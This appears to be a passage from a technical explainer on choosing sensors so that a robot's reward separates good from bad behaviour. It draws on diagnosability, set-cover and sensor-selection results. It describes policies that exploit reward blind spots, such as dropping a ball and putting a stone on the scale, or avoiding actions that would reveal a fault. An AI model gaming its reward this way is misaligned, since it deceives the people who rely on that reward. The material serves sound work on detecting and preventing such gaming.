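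Finding the smallest sufficient set of sensors is a *set cover* problem. No known algorithm solves it quickly in every case, but a greedy method comes reasonably close by repeatedly adding the sensor that separates the most remaining pairs, or the most per unit of cost if prices differ. Suppose there are N pairs and the smallest sufficient set has k sensors. Those k sensors separate all the remaining pairs, so at least one of them separates at least 1/k of those pairs, and the greedy choice separates at least as many. After t greedy choices, at most N(1 − 1/k)ᵗ pairs remain, which is less than one once t reaches k ln N. With 1,000 good and 1,000 bad states, N is a million and ln N is about 13.8, so the greedy method chooses at most 14 times the minimum number of sensors.

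In the example, every sensor separates two pairs, so the first choice is a tie. If the method starts with sensor 2, it has to add both others. A final pass that drops any unnecessary sensor then removes sensor 2.

The same table also shows how many faults the sensors tolerate. By the 2s + 1 rule, at least three sensors must separate each pair for the reward to be correct despite one corrupt sensor. Only sensor 1 separates A from C, and only sensor 3 separates B from C, so the designer needs three copies of each, or six sensors in all. The greedy method still works if it counts how many more separating sensors each pair needs. But the copies add tolerance only if no single action can corrupt several of them.

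### Logs that leave out events

Listing pairs of whole behaviors is rarely practical, because a robot with ten choices at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible action sequences. If a designer can describe the robot and its surroundings as a finite set of states with events that lead from one to another, a program can compare the behaviors without listing them.

Suppose each sensor records every occurrence of one kind of event, and the combined log keeps the events in order without recording times. Yin (2019), in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, describes the resulting sensor map, called the *natural projection* P. It erases the events that no sensor records. If ε is the empty sequence, s a sequence of events and σ the next event, then P(ε) = ε, and

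P(sσ) = P(s)σ if a sensor records σ, and P(sσ) = P(s) otherwise.

Suppose a robot has to put a ball in a drawer and close the drawer. One sensor records "pick" and another records "close". The behaviors "pick, place, close" and "pick, drop, close" both produce the log "pick, close", so they earn the same reward even though the second leaves the ball on the floor.

Two event sensors can together separate behaviors that neither separates alone. For example, a robot that closes the drawer before it places the ball leaves the ball on top instead of inside. A sensor for "place" records one event in either order, and so does a sensor for "close", but the two together show which came first. A table with one column per sensor would not show this benefit, and a greedy method that evaluates adding one sensor at a time could assign no value to either.

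### Running two copies of the system

Engineers who look for hidden faults in machines ask whether they can eventually detect a fault from the log. In 1995, Sampath and colleagues defined a system as *diagnosable* if there is a fixed number k such that, once a fault has occurred and at least k more events have followed, every behavior with the same log contains a fault. In the drawer task, the fault is the drop.

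To test this, a program runs two copies of the model. Copy 1 may have a fault, but copy 2 may not. When a sensor records an event, both copies have to perform it together, which keeps their logs equal. Either copy can perform an unrecorded event alone. For the drawer task, the program finds this path:

| Step | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Log of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick | Holding the ball | Holding the ball | pick |
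| Copy 1 drops | Ball on the floor | Holding the ball | pick |
| Copy 2 places | Ball on the floor | Ball in the drawer | pick |
| Both close | Ball on the floor, drawer closed | Ball in the drawer, drawer closed | pick, close |

If the robot then waits while a clock adds the same ticks to both logs, the copies can continue this way forever. The system is not diagnosable if copy 1 can have a fault and the two copies can then enter a loop that they can repeat without end. If there is no such loop, the logs must differ within a limited number of events. (The test assumes that the system never stops and that it cannot go on forever without a recorded event.)

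Putting a scale in the drawer to record "place" fixes the problem. After copy 1 drops the ball, it has no ball to place, and copy 2 can no longer place its ball without logging an entry that copy 1 lacks. The two copies therefore cannot continue with equal logs. The log "pick, close" now occurs only after a drop.

Diagnosability allows a delay before a fault is detected, but the designer usually has to compute a reward when the episode ends. The designer can adapt the test to check whether both copies of the model can finish the episode with equal logs but true values that differ by more than δ. The model's states must then record whatever the true value depends on, such as whether the robot scratched the drawer earlier.

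A weaker version of diagnosability requires only that each fault have at least one possible continuation that would reveal it. This is not enough for a reward, because the policy chooses the continuation and may get more reward by avoiding any that reveal the fault.

### How much computation this takes

The original test for diagnosability took time exponential in the number of states. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2001), in *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems*, replaced it with one that takes polynomial time, and later versions take time proportional to the square of the number of states. Miao, Jančar and colleagues, in *Diagnosability Verification for Automata and Petri Nets*, prove that no algorithm can be substantially faster unless a standard conjecture is false. The conjecture is that, given two lists of vectors of zeros and ones, finding a perpendicular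 pair with one vector from each list takes about as long as comparing every pair.

A model with 100,000 states has up to 10¹⁰ pairs, which a computer can handle. But the number of states grows quickly with the number of components. Ten components with ten states each can have 10¹⁰ joint states and 10²⁰ pairs. For k components with up to n states each, the direct method takes time of order n²ᵏ, and Miao and colleagues give evidence that the exponent must grow in proportion to k. Rintanen, in *Diagnosers and Diagnosability of Succinct Transition Systems*, notes that a compact description of a system can be exponentially smaller than its state space, as when 30 yes-or-no facts about a room describe about a billion states.

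Choosing sensors is harder than checking them. Yoo and Lafortune (2002), in *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems*, prove that finding the smallest set of recorded events that makes a system diagnosable is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. According to *On the Complexity and Approximability of Optimal Sensor Selection for Kalman Filtering* (2017), choosing sensors to minimize a filter's estimation error in noisy linear systems is also NP-hard in general, and researchers often use greedy methods.

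Rohloff, Khuller and Kortsarz (2005), in *Approximating the Minimal Sensor Selection for Supervisory Control*, study a similar choice for a controller that has to keep a system within its specification. They turn it into the problem of removing the cheapest set of colors that cuts every path between two points in a graph with colored edges. This fits the two-copy test if each event is a color, because adding a sensor for an event removes every step in which one copy performs that event alone. The sensors are sufficient when no remaining path leads to a forbidden pair of states. The paper shows that finding even a good approximation to the cheapest set probably takes more than polynomial time.

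In one of their examples, the sensors for four events α, β, γ and λ cost 7, 4, 5 and 2. The sensor for α is enough on its own, and so are any two of the other three. The smallest sufficient set is therefore the sensor for α, which costs 7, but the cheapest is the pair for β and λ, which costs 6.

A designer can settle for a set from which no sensor can be removed without failing the test. *Optimal sensor selection for discrete-event systems with partial observation* (Jiang, Kumar and Garcia, 2003) uses a criterion of this kind, under which the sensors provide enough information for a desired property but no coarser choice would. To find such a set, the designer can start with every sensor, try removing each in turn, and leave it out if the rest still pass the test. One pass is enough, because adding sensors never merges behaviors that were separate. In the example from Rohloff and colleagues,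 trying to remove the most expensive sensors first leaves β and λ, but trying β, γ and λ first leaves only α. Some order always leads to the cheapest set, but finding that order is as hard as the original problem.

Once the sensors are in place, the designer also needs a program that finds the states that fit the log so far. Yin describes an *observer* that does this for every possible log. Building the whole observer can take exponential time, but updating the set of possible states after each new event takes only polynomial time. Later events can also narrow down an earlier state. In one of Yin's examples, two states are possible after two events, and a third event shows which one the system had been in. If the reward can be computed after later readings arrive, it may therefore need fewer sensors.

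### What the acting agent needs to observe

Choosing the sensors that an agent uses to select its actions is a separate decision from choosing those that determine its reward. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes passive tasks, such as working out what happened, from active tasks, such as planning. Scoring an episode is a passive task, and selecting the agent's actions is an active one.

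Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, study which observations an agent needs. In one example, an agent starts in a random cell of a 3 × 3 grid, other than the goal in the bottom right. An agent that always knows its position needs 2.25 steps on average. An agent can match this with only two sensors, in the top and middle cells of the right-hand column, by moving down when it detects a sensor and right otherwise. If the sensors are in the middle and right cells of the top row instead, the average rises to 2.75 steps.

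A reward for reaching the goal needs only one sensor, at the goal. The agent's two sensors could not replace it, because they give the same reading at the goal as in six other cells. The goal sensor would not help the agent choose a direction. Giving the agent more sensors doesn't fix a flaw in the reward. The designer can also compute the reward from instruments that stay in the training laboratory, whereas the agent needs its own sensors wherever it works.

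Konsta and colleagues ask whether an agent limited to a certain number of different observations can keep its average cost of reaching a goal below a threshold. They prove that no algorithm can answer this in every case. If the agent has no memory and always responds to an observation with the same action, the problem is NP-complete. If the agent has no memory but can choose actions at random, a polynomial amount of computer memory is enough to solve the problem, though it may take much longer. Their program solved some cases with up to about 600 states.

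Zvizdenco and colleagues made this approach about 1,000 times faster, then developed a method for much larger problems. The new method first groups states that have the same set of best actions. In the 3 × 3 grid, right and down are equally good in the four cells at the top left, only down is best in the right-hand column, and only right is best in the bottom row. The first group shares a best action with each of the other two, so it can share an observation with either, and two observations are enough. The method then tests ways of combining groups instead of individual states. For the grids they studied, this leaves at most 966 combinations.

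The method solved problems with 100,000 to 200,000 states when it was allowed enough observations for the best possible performance. With one observation fewer, the reported examples are much smaller, such as a 7 × 7 grid, and the method can miss a solution because it never splits a group.

### Finding every sufficient sensor

A designer may want to know all the sensors that would work before deciding which to build. Zhang and Shell (2020), in *Abstractions for computing all robotic sensors that suffice to solve a planning problem*, compute every sensor map for which some plan is certain to reach a goal. The sensors can be noisy, so one state can produce several readings. Their program builds a tree of the sets of states the robot might be in after each action and reading. It then works backward from the goal and keeps the sensor maps that allow a plan to succeed.

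In one problem, a robot that is unsure of its starting position has to reach a charger without falling down the stairs. The model has 22 states and 11 kinds of observation. The program summarizes the solutions in one list of 767 sets of observations, from which it can generate a very large number of sensors. Some are familiar, such as a GPS-like position sensor and a contact sensor, while others can't be implemented with any known hardware. In a second problem, the robot measures angles with a timer, and there are 2,183 sensor maps for a noiseless timer and 235,807 for a noisy one. Zhang and Shell acknowledge that their programs handle only small problems.

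The list of sufficient sensors is simpler for a reward. If the tolerance is zero, the coarsest sufficient sensor reports only the true value. If the tolerance is positive, there may be several coarsest sufficient sensors. For example, if three states are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.5, a designer can merge the middle state with either of the others but cannot merge all three.

### When the model or the true value is missing

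These methods need a model of the reachable states and a definition of true value. A guarantee for the model may not hold for the real system if the model leaves something out. For example, the scale in the drawer distinguishes a placed ball from a dropped one, but a robot could drop the ball and put a stone on the scale. If the model doesn't include this event, the sensors still pass the two-copy test.

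Without a reliable model, the designer can search for behaviors that earn high reward, for example by training several policies from different starting points, and check the outcomes of the best-scoring episodes with instruments that the reward does not use. In a simulator, the designer can read the full state instead. The designer must then distinguish each bad, high-scoring episode from good ones. If its readings match those of a good episode, this requires another sensor, but if they differ, changing the scoring rule may be enough. The designer can also use CriticHack's check before training to detect mistakes that someone already knows to label.

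The search should be at least as strong as the training that will follow, because a weaker one may miss behaviors that training later finds. Even if a strong search finds nothing, the sensors may still be insufficient.

If the designer has a model but no formula for true value, the two-copy program can list pairs of behaviors that leave the same log. A person can then compare what happened in each pair, including what the sensors miss, and decide whether the difference matters. The person has to judge only these pairs. If the person is unsure about a pair, the designer can add a sensor that distinguishes the two behaviors and decide later how to score them.
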